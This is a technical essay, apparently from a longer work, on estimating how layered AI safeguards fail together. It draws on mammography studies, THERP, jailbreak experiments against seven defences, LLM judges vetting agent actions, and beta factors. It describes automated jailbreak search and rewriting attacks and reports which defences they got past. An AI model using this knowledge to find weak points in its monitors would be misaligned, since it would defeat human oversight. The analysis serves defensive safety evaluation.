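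This shared cause of failure is the easiest to overlook in a harm tree because the official procedure shows a person reading the case alone. If that person asks an assistant built on the same base model as the classifiers, the review adds another safeguard with the same blind spots. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites recent studies of data labelling and of real sessions with coding agents in which AI output measurably changed what people produced.

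### Mammograms read with a computer aid

The most detailed evidence on how a machine's misses affect an expert comes from breast cancer screening. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) so that the person reading it doesn't overlook them. The reader then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, began with the diagram most engineers would draw, in which reader and software search for signs of cancer side by side and a sign escapes only if both overlook it. They gave up this model for several reasons. Mammograms that are hard for the reader may also be hard for the software. Nobody can observe where noticing a sign ends and judging it begins. Readers may also treat a sign differently if the software has marked it. Strigini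 and colleagues replaced the diagram with

P(reader misses) = P(aid succeeds) × P(reader misses | aid succeeds) + P(aid fails) × P(reader misses | aid fails).

This formula makes no assumption about how the aid affects the reader. In their illustrative example, a tenth of cancers are difficult. The aid fails on 41% of these, and the reader misses 90% of the ones it fails on and 40% of the ones it marks. The aid fails on 7% of easy cancers, and the reader misses 18% of the ones it fails on and 14% of the ones it marks. Reader and aid together miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the aid's failure rate to a tenth on easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7%, while doing so on difficult ones lowers it to 17.1%. Even with a perfect aid, the reader would miss 16.6%, because they would still misjudge some cancers that it had marked.

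Readers may miss more cancers when a computer aid fails because the aid misled them, or because those cancers are hard to see. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) has data on both explanations. The study used mammograms from 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the aid had missed. Twenty readers used the aid, and 19 others read the same films without it. The table gives the share of cancers that readers correctly recalled for further tests.

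| What the aid had done | Readers with the aid | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |

Readers without the aid also did much worse on the unmarked cancers, finding 46% of them compared with 90% of the marked ones. This part of the dependence comes from shared difficulty, and the aid appears to have added the further drop from 46% to 21%. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on X-ray. Excluding them, readers found 54% of the unmarked cancers without the aid and 33% with it. The differences in the last two rows were statistically significant, but the one in the first row was not.

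Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the aid also knew it from an earlier trial in which it missed fewer cancers, and nobody warned them that this set of cases was different. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion as before. A reviewer is in a similar position when an update makes their AI tool worse and nobody tells them.

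The aid also helped when it left a healthy patient's films unmarked. Readers using it made the right decision 94% of the time in these cases, compared with 88% for readers without it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. Some may have searched the unmarked films less thoroughly, while others may have dismissed a faint sign because the aid had not marked it.

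Such reassurance can be sensible. Suppose 1% of exchanges in a product are harmful, and a tool flags 95% of these and 10% of the harmless ones. An unflagged exchange then has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being harmful, so it makes sense for a reviewer with limited time to spend less of it on unflagged exchanges. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, warn that words like "over-reliance" may reflect a misunderstanding of this behaviour. Telling reviewers to be more careful won't change those odds. But the odds are based on ordinary traffic, and they don't apply to an attacker who has found a way past the tool, because all of that attacker's exchanges go unflagged.

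Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, re-analysed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers each read 180 mammograms twice, once with the aid and once without. The original researchers had found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo and colleagues found that, with the aid, the 44 less accurate readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most accurate readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones. The size of the second effect is uncertain, because there were only six of these readers and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the results. The finding still suggests that the most skilled reviewers may lose the most from a tool's advice on hard cases.

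Reader and aid remain dependent even when they work separately, because both miss more of the harder cancers. In the same data, the aid marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones, and the 44 readers working alone recalled 90% and 29%. If their misses were independent within each group, about 14% of all cancers would be missed by both, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives 8%. Hiding the aid's output from readers would not remove this part of the dependence.

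Patient Care's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* describes a study with a similar but smaller effect. Doctors found 37.4% of the cancers the aid didn't mark when they worked without it, and 30.1% when they used it. The aid made almost no difference for the cancers it did mark. Doctors found 82.7% of those without it and 83.1% with it.

### Wrong advice, right advice and experience

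In a newer experiment, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers only simulated the AI, and part of the gap arises because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, not only because wrong ones misled them.

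Two other medical studies also found that experience protects people from AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. These errors are false alarms, so they waste time but don't raise the probability of a miss. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

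The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, a task similar to content moderation. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort and when they had a more favourable view of AI. A reviewer's probability of missing an error may therefore depend on how much effort it takes to disagree with the AI.

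*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives reasons to expect less automation bias among professionals. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. However, the mammography readers in the City University studies were also professionals doing their usual task.

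AI help often improves detection overall. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, junior trainees found 61.6% of cancers with AI and 56.9% without it, and senior trainees found 64.1% with AI and 55.4% without it. Consultants' results did not change significantly. These results don't conflict with the evidence on wrong advice, because an aid that is usually right can help more on the cases it gets right than it hurts on the rest. The overall result is useful to a company deciding whether to buy the tool, but a harm tree that already includes the tool's misses requires the reviewer's miss rate on those cases.

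### Dependence levels from nuclear control rooms

Engineers have long had a way to assign such conditional rates without measuring them. In 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, in a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When one human action follows another, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between them. Each level has a formula that uses N, the probability that the second action fails if the two are independent, to calculate the probability that it fails given that the first has failed.

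| Dependence | Conditional probability of failure | If N = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.20 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.24 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.31 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.60 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Every formula has the form N + d(1 − N), where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. Dependence therefore reduces the second person's chance of success by a fixed fraction d. If the two failures have the same overall probability, d equals phi.

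At high dependence, the conditional miss rate can't fall below 0.5. Training that cut the reviewer's own miss rate from 0.20 to 0.10 would lower the conditional miss rate only from 0.60 to 0.55. Reducing the dependence to moderate would lower it to 0.31, even if the reviewer's own miss rate stayed at 0.20.

Swain and Guttmann wrote these formulas for people carrying out procedures in nuclear control rooms, and they set the values of d by expert judgement. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, question how those values were chosen and revise them using experimental results. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, note that the levels don't cover the range of possible dependence consistently, with a wide gap between 1/7 and 1/2. THERP also assumes that a person made the first failure, so applying it to someone who follows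 a machine goes beyond what it was designed for.

The mammography results allow a rough check. Readers without the aid missed 32% of the cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' set. Taking this as N, THERP gives a conditional miss rate of 0.42 at moderate dependence and 0.66 at high dependence. Readers with the aid missed about 61% of the cancers that the aid had missed, which is closer to the high level. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, radiologists misread between 55% (the most experienced) and 80% (the least experienced) of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. Although both sets of cases contained far more machine errors than ordinary work does, 0.60 is a defensible starting value for a reviewer who sees the verdict of an AI tool that shares the classifiers' blind spots. This value would triple the running example's 0.00005. For cases that triage has set aside, the value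 is 1.

A reviewer's overall miss rate doesn't show how often the reviewer misses harmful cases that the tool also misses. If the tool misses 5% of harmful cases, and the reviewer misses 60% of those and about 18% of the rest, the reviewer's overall miss rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.18, or about 0.20.

### Remedies and what they cost

Some easy remedies can make matters worse. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations of the AI's output can increase over-reliance, although they help when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a study by Kunar, Montana and Watson in which people who were told how accurate an aid was became worse at detecting cancer because they relied on it more.

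A blind first reading, in which the reviewer records a decision before seeing any AI output, has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports a small study that also supports it. The software has to enforce the order, because Alberdi and colleagues' readers had instructions to examine the films before looking at the aid's output and still did worse with the aid than without it.

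The company also has to decide what happens when the reviewer and the AI disagree. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure of automation bias that counts how often wrong AI output overturns a correct first judgement. If reviewers can change their minds after seeing the AI's verdict, they will drop some harmful cases they had first caught. Letting every first judgement of "harmful" stand prevents this but raises more false alarms. Blind reading also takes time. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on lung scans, found that reading took longer when the AI's output came second, though the increase was not statistically significant. For most products, the bigger problem is that reading every case blind removes the labour savings triage was meant to provide.

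A cheaper option is to send reviewers a random sample of the cases that triage set aside. Suppose triage sets aside a million exchanges a month, 100 of them harmful. A random 2% sample is 20,000 exchanges, which take about 330 hours to read at a minute each and include two harmful ones on average. Reviewing the sample therefore stops almost no harm, but it gives the company a rough estimate of what triage lets through. If a month's sample contained no harmful exchanges, the true number among the million could still be as high as about 150.

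The company can instead measure the reviewer with seeded test cases. It mixes exchanges it knows to be harmful into the reviewer's queue, including some that the AI tool wrongly marked as safe. If the reviewer approves 60 of 100 cases that the tool missed, the conditional miss rate is about 0.60, give or take 0.10. Someone has to write convincing cases and replace them as reviewers learn to recognise them. Adding too many would also change what the test measures, because people read differently when they expect more harmful cases. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which mammogram readers' accuracy in a test with many cancers had little relation to their accuracy in the clinic.

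An honest, careful reviewer can still be wrong if all the evidence came through the tool. In one of He and Yu's examples, a group of reviewers who all use the same model withstands one corrupted source because they draw on separate evidence. In the running example, a reviewer could run the suspected attack code on an isolated machine instead of reading an AI's description of it. This requires a skilled person and takes far longer than reading a summary, so a company could do it for only a small share of cases. If an AI tool chooses those cases, the harmful exchanges it overlooks will never be tested this way.

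## Measuring whether two safeguards fail together

A company can test a human reviewer with cases that it knows the AI tool missed. Automated safeguards are easier to test, because a program can run them all on the same harmful cases and count how many cases get past all of them. Two studies from 2026 did this. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed attacked a stack of seven defences against jailbreaks. For *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang ran a set of written rules and several language models on the same list of actions that an AI agent might take. Both studies are preprints from very small teams, and Yang's earlier project produced the rules and most of the test cases.

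### Seven safeguards and a hundred behaviours

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. For each of 100 harmful tasks from a benchmark, they ran an automated search for a prompt that would make the model carry out the task. The search kept the most promising prompts and recombined them. They ran it on each model without safeguards and with each safeguard separately, three times per setup with different random seeds. A language model graded whether each answer was harmful.

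They also tried an attack in which a language model read each reply and rewrote its own prompt. The table gives the success rates of both attacks on Vicuna.

| Safeguard | How it works | Prompt search | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing improbable text | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks prompts with odd-looking pieces of text | 0.74 | 0.24 |
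| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's activations | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the model's activations | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Perturbation vote | Alters copies of the prompt and takes the majority response | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the answer | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The rewriting attack tried about 24 prompts per behaviour and the search about 720, so the rewriting attack's lower rates don't show that it is a weaker method. The order of the safeguards within each column, though, changes completely from one attack to the other. The refusal prompt did nothing against the search but was the best defence against the rewriting attack, while the guard model was excellent against the search and hardly better than nothing against the rewriting attack. Any figure for how two of these safeguards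 fail together therefore applies only to the attack used to measure it.

### Three quantities

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three things that a tester might measure:

- Shared behaviours: the tester attacks each safeguard separately and checks whether the same behaviours got through both. Different prompts may have succeeded in each case.
- Shared prompts: the tester sends identical prompts to both safeguards and counts how many get past both.
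- The assembled stack: the tester attacks all the safeguards at once and records the success rate.

A harm tree needs the rate for shared prompts, or the success rate against the assembled stack if attackers adapt to the whole product.

### A control with no safeguards

For shared behaviours, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the fifteen pairs that didn't include the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared the three runs of the search against the bare Vicuna model, which had no safeguard, and phi between those runs was 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. The same search tends to succeed on the same behaviours, so the high phi between safeguards isn't strong evidence that they share weaknesses.

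If a tester attacked two safeguards that did nothing, phi would be about 0.62. A tester without this control might replace one of them with a different design to reduce the correlation. Five of the fifteen real pairs had a phi above the control's average, but by at most 0.026, which is much less than the 0.094 range of the control values.

The safeguards are still correlated, with phi around 0.6, so multiplying their success rates would give the wrong answer. The control shows only that the experiment can't trace this correlation to anything the safeguards have in common. If a shared feature did contribute, the experiment might miss it. The two probes read the same network and learned from the same examples, and they had the highest phi of any pair, 0.646. But with only 100 behaviours, the 95% interval for a typical pair is 0.34 wide, far too wide to distinguish 0.646 from 0.62.

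Repeating the attack once isn't enough for the control. On Llama-2, two runs gave a phi of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards had a higher phi, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, with individual values from 0.17 to 0.50, which made the comparison useless.

The grader also adds some noise. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had it judge identical answers again, 4.7% of its verdicts changed. The phi between two full gradings of the same answers was 0.93, so most of the variation between runs comes from the search. One of the researchers labelled 618 of the answers by hand without seeing the grader's verdicts. With those labels, the control moved to 0.59, and no pair exceeded it.

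### Sending the same prompts to every safeguard

To compare the safeguards on shared prompts, the researchers collected the 800 final prompts from the eight searches on Vicuna (one search for each safeguard and one for the bare model) and sent all of them to every safeguard. Phi between pairs of safeguards now ranged from 0.02 to 1.

The pair with a phi of 1 was the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe. They correlated perfectly because neither blocked any prompts, so the user always got the bare model's answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the bare model in such a test and calculating each safeguard's phi with it. A value near 1 shows that the safeguard changes almost nothing. Four of the seven safeguards had a phi of 0.94 or more with the bare model, and the guard model had 0.07.

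The success rates in this study already include the assistant's own failure to refuse, which is a separate box in the running example. Multiplying the rates for two safeguards would therefore count that failure twice. The success rates against the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly check are 0.72 and 0.74, which multiply to 0.53, but the rate against the two combined was still 0.72.

A safeguard's block rate can also overstate how much protection it adds. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its phi with the bare model was 0.97. It was mostly blocking prompts Llama-2 would have refused anyway.

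### Attacking the assembled stack

With all seven safeguards in place, the search succeeded on 2.3% of attempts against Vicuna. The guard model alone let through 3%, leaving too few successes to tell whether the other six added anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore removed the guard model and attacked the remaining six. The table compares the result with the other estimates. The product in the first row is calculated from the rates in the earlier table.

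| How to obtain the figure | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate success rates | 0.14 |
| Count the behaviours on which all six separate attacks succeeded | 0.473 |
| Attack the six-layer stack directly | 0.573 |
| Attack the best single safeguard of the six | 0.647 |

Adding five layers to the best one reduced the attack success rate by 0.074. The predicted reduction was 0.174 from counting overlapping failures and about 0.5 from multiplying the attack success rates for each layer. None of the four two-layer stacks tested did better than its stronger layer alone. On Llama-2, the attack success rate was 0.063 for the six-layer stack and 0.053 for its best layer alone. Counting overlapping failures had predicted 0.013 for the stack.

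Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 0.473 and 0.573 to interactions between the layers. The control suggests another cause, random variation between runs. Two runs against the bare model each succeed on about 74% of behaviours, with a phi of 0.62, so both succeed on about 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 67%. A tester who mistook those runs for two safeguards would predict a success rate of 0.67 when the true rate, with no safeguards, is 0.74. This error of 0.07 is about as large as the gap for the four two-layer stacks, which ranged from 0.067 to 0.087. One of those stacks consisted of the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly check, which blocked almost nothing and so had little opportunity to interact.

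The preprint's first version, from August 2026, reported the opposite error. Counting overlaps predicted 0.19 for the six-layer stack, but the direct attack never succeeded. A direct attack may find nothing only because the search is too weak, which is a reason to be cautious about any success rate of zero. Searches in the August version could also share random numbers, which made some pairs of safeguards look more alike than they were. The phi range of 0.30 to 0.75 that Yang cites for this stack comes from that version. In the November version, every search has its own random numbers and starts from prompts that already work on the bare model.

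### False refusals

Stacking safeguards also makes a product refuse more harmless requests. Any one safeguard can refuse a request, so false refusals belong under an OR gate, where positive dependence lowers the total. On 100 harmless prompts similar in form to the harmful ones, the Vicuna model refused 8 without safeguards. With one safeguard at a time, refusals ranged from 8 with either text filter alone to 39 with the refusal prompt. Sixty of the 100 prompts were refused by at least one safeguard, compared with 81 if the refusals had been independent, because several safeguards refused the same prompts.

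The assembled stack refused 83 prompts, including every prompt that any safeguard had refused alone and 23 that none had. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote change what the model receives but don't block anything themselves, and the probes then read a model that is already responding to altered text. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

The six-layer stack without the guard model refused 82 of the 100 harmless prompts and still let through 57% of the attacks. A developer who relied on separate tests would have expected fewer refusals and fewer successful attacks.

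### Rules and judges for agent actions

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a database or publish a password in one step, so some developers check each action before it runs. Yang tested two kinds of check on 1,119 written examples of agent actions. The rule layer consists of 174 text patterns that recognise risky commands. The judges are four language models (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) that read each action and return a verdict. A miss means failing to block an action labelled for blocking, and 560 of the examples had that label. No attacker adapted to the checks, so the results don't show how well they would work against a determined opponent.

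Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed the same 29, or 5.2%. Each judge therefore missed about half of the actions the other missed, which would mean a beta factor slightly below 0.5. The rule layer missed 13.4%, but it shared only seven misses with Opus, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

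Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts this for methods that tend to fail on different inputs. A pattern matcher fails when a command has an unfamiliar form, even if its purpose is obvious, while a language model is more likely to fail when the form is familiar but the purpose is unclear.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses the dependence as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, meaning how many independent layers would let through as much as the real stack does:

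equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of the product of the two rates. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, and ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the pair is worth 1.3 layers. If the misses were independent, it would be worth 2.

The lowest possible value can be above 1. If a classifier's miss rate is 0.05 and a reviewer's is 0.20, their geometric mean g is 0.10. When the reviewer misses everything the classifier misses, the joint miss rate is 0.05 and the formula gives 1.3, even though the reviewer adds nothing. Readers need to see the minimum next to the result.

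A judge could also answer "review", which sends the action to a person. The table treats that answer as a miss.

| Stack | Actions that every layer missed (of 560) | Equivalent layers | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
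| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |

The six pairs of judges ranged from 1.22 to 1.44, and the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge ranged from 1.86 to 2.09. The rules and one judge were therefore worth more than all four judges together.

If the two classifiers in the running example were worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, as the two judges were, they would jointly miss between 1.3% (0.05^1.44) and 2.6% (0.05^1.22) of harmful requests, instead of 0.25%. If the other two safeguards were independent, the whole stack would miss between 0.00027 and 0.00052, five to ten times the original 0.00005. This assumes that a figure measured on agent actions with miss rates around 10% also holds for chat requests at 5%, which nobody has tested.

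Using judges from several companies helped little. GPT-5.5 seemed slightly more independent of the Claude judges than they were of one another, but its verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the model version or settings. Yang added a DeepSeek judge with complete records, and pairing it with each of the other judges was equivalent to having 1.26 to 1.34 independent layers. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes, and the ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5.

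The equivalent-layer figures were more stable than the miss rates. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later collection with slightly different conditions. In the later collection, the pairs of judges were equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 layers and the pairs with rules to 1.88 to 2.18, almost the same as before. A developer who changes models should therefore expect to remeasure the miss rates, even if the dependence stays roughly the same.

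The developer also needs to know which model gave each verdict. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for all 112 batches in one collection, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the log field that named the model.

### What another layer adds

A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. For each possible trio of the four judges, Yang counted the actions that the trio missed but an added layer caught. Over the four trios, the counts summed to 86 for the rule layer and 22 for the judge left out of the trio, although both had miss rates between 13% and 14%.

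Yang then added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The stacks' miss rates didn't change, because every trio of judges had already caught all the harmful actions that the new rules flagged. The rule layer also looked less independent of the judges on the cloud examples, since its remaining misses coincided more with theirs. One set of rules can't show that such additions are always redundant, but it does show that a layer can score better when tested separately without lowering the stack's miss rate.

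### Failing to find dependence

The rule layer's phi with the judges was close to zero (median 0.014), and none of its four pairs had a statistically significant correlation. Yang also tested whether this was enough to call the misses independent and concluded it wasn't.

The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the rule layer misses an action when a judge also misses it, divided by the odds that it misses an action when the judge catches it. If the two are independent, the ratio is 1. Yang would have accepted a pair as "independent, or near enough" if its 90% interval lay between 0.5 and 2. No pair passed after correction for running four tests. The interval for the rule layer and GPT-5.5 was wide, from 0.31 to 10, because they shared only two misses.

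Yang had also planned a looser test, which required phi to be below 0.3. All four pairs with rules passed it, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose misses were clearly related (odds ratio 8.5). Yang had included the pairs of judges to catch this kind of error, and so discarded the test.

Seven joint misses in 560 cases are compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%. An analyst could defensibly use 1.4% as the joint miss rate for the rules and Opus in a harm tree, but should also try 2.6%.

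A layer can also be independent but ineffective. The rule layer missed about 6% of the actions in two collections, but Yang's project had used one to tune the rules and the other to patch gaps in them. It missed 52.9% of the actions in the third collection, which covered cloud identity, software supply chains and other areas the rules weren't designed for. With that miss rate, even a perfectly independent layer would only roughly halve the number of actions that get through.

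Yang's last check used 598 risky code snippets from another team's benchmark, RedCode. Every layer missed most of them. The pairs with rules were about halfway between complete overlap and independence. They did better than the pairs of judges but much worse than on Yang's own examples. This is the fairest comparison, because Yang's project did not choose the snippets.

### How much of the correlation is difficulty

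Both studies estimated how much of the correlation arises because some cases are hard for every safeguard. Their estimates range from about a third to more than four fifths.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a behaviour's difficulty by how often the search succeeded on the bare model. Holding difficulty constant reduced the average phi of the fifteen pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They also fitted a statistical model in which the safeguards shared only difficulty, and it predicted a phi of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. Holding difficulty constant reduced the average phi by only 34% on Llama-2, and by 48% with the rewriting attack on Vicuna.

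Yang scored an action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, then calculated what share of two judges' joint misses above the product of their individual miss rates came from difficulty. Scoring with the two remaining judges gave 54% or 62%, depending on how Yang counted "review". Adding the rule layer to the score lowered these shares to 32% and 48%, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a language model.

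The percentages disagree partly because one study measures a fall in phi and the other measures a share of the excess joint misses. They also depend on how precisely difficulty is measured, because an imprecise measure leaves some difficulty in the remainder, as probably happened in Kohli's study of judges. The setting matters too. The search broke about three quarters of the behaviours on Vicuna, so the outcome depended largely on the behaviour. On Llama-2 it broke about 15%, and luck played a larger part.

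The remainder isn't evidence of a shared mechanism either. Yang looked for one directly by testing whether commands disguised by encoding were more likely to fool two judges at once. They were less likely to, although at most three joint misses involved such commands.

The split doesn't change the joint miss rate used in a harm tree, but it matters to a developer who wants to lower that rate. Replacing a judge with another company's model would help if the judges shared a flaw specific to one company's models, but not if they missed actions that confuse language models in general.

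### Too few failures to compare

Testing whether two safeguards fail together requires failures, and a good safeguard rarely fails. The guard model let through only 9 of the search's 300 attempts on Vicuna. Its phi with the other safeguards was between 0.01 and 0.11, which looks like the diversity a designer would want.

But with miss rates of 0.03 for the guard model and 0.72 for the likelihood filter, phi can't exceed about 0.11. The measured value was 0.110, so apparently everything that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

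On Llama-2, the guard model let through 1% of attempts. Its failures in one run had almost no relation to its failures in another in two of three comparisons (phi = −0.01 for both), but were strongly correlated in the third (phi = 0.70). The full seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attempts, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 1%.

More test cases help, but the number needed rises quickly as the safeguards improve. Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of harmful requests, so they would both miss 0.01% if their failures were independent. If a test of 560 harmful requests finds no joint miss, the true joint rate could still be about 0.5%, fifty times higher. Yang had the same difficulty with one collection of 129 actions labeled as ones to block. The rules shared no misses with any judge on these actions, so Yang could only put a lower limit of 1.4 to 1.6 on the number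 of equivalent layers.

A better attack can produce the failures needed to measure dependence. The rewriting attack got past the guard model 58 times in 300 instead of 9, which is enough to compare with another safeguard's record. But the resulting figure would describe only that attack, and Alotaibi and Ahmed regard measuring dependence between strong safeguards as an unsolved problem.

### When a safeguard passes the case to a person

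In Yang's study, GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions that it should have blocked. The other judges each did so between 2 and 17 times, and the rules did so 3 times. A "review" answer prevents harm only if a person then stops the action. The table shows the five conclusions that changed when Yang scored every result twice, counting "review" first as a success and then as a failure.

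| Result | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, about average |
| Phi between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25, the lowest among the judges | At least 0.33, similar to the rest |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions that GPT-5.5 caught after the three Claude judges missed them | 21 | 13 |
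| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge (Claude pairs: 1.21 to 1.32) | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

GPT-5.5 often referred cases for review. Counting "review" as a catch favoured it every time, because this made frequent referral look like accuracy and independence from the other judges.

In a harm tree, the right miss rate lies between the two columns and depends on how many referred cases the reviewer misses. GPT-5.5 let 8 of the 560 actions through and referred 47. A reviewer who misses 20% of referred cases would let through about 9 of those 47, for a combined miss rate of 3.1%. If the reviewer relies on an AI tool and misses 60%, the combined rate is 6.5%. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so a developer would have to measure the reviewer's miss rate on referred cases, which are probably harder than average because the judge was unsure about them.

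## Adding a common-cause fraction: the beta factor and its relatives

A developer without joint test results still needs an estimate of how often safeguards fail together. Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1970s and introduced the beta factor, a fixed fraction of each component's failures that they assumed would also disable its backups.

### From diesel generators to classifiers

Karl Fleming of General Atomics, an American nuclear company, proposed the beta-factor method in 1974. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) describes Fleming's example, a pair of diesel generators of which only one has to work. Failure records gave a beta of 0.133. With a failure rate of one per 1,000 hours, two independent generators would both fail during a 100-hour run about 0.9% of the time, if nobody repaired them. Including the shared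 failures raises this to about 2%.

Suppose each of two components fails with probability q. The method splits q into a shared part, βq, and a separate part, (1−β)q. Both components fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails separately:

P(both) ≈ βq + ((1−β)q)².

When q is small, the first term is much larger than the second, so the result is roughly proportional to q rather than to its square.

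The three automated layers in the running example have miss probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. An event that defeats all three can't be more common than the misses of the best layer, so the analyst applies beta to 0.05. With a beta of 0.1, the shared event has a probability of 0.005. If the reviewer is independent, the shared event gets past the whole stack with probability 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001. The layers' remaining independent misses add 0.045 × 0.095 × 0.045 × 0.20, or about 0.00004. The total is about 0.00104, or 21 times the independent product of 0.00005.

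The choice of group can matter as much as the choice of beta. If the reviewer relies on an AI tool with the same blind spots, the reviewer belongs in the group. The shared event then makes the reviewer fail too, and the total is about 0.005. Leaving the reviewer out and raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 would give almost the same total.

### The judges' beta and the hardware range

An analyst who does have joint results can run the formula backwards. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 59 of 560 harmful actions, and 29 of these were the same. Solving

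29/560 = β × 59/560 + ((1−β) × 59/560)²

gives a beta of about 0.46. This is a little below 29/59, or 0.49, because the formula attributes a few of the joint misses to chance. The exact 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 3.5% to 7.3%, which corresponds to a beta between 0.28 and 0.69 if the individual miss rates stay at 10.5%.
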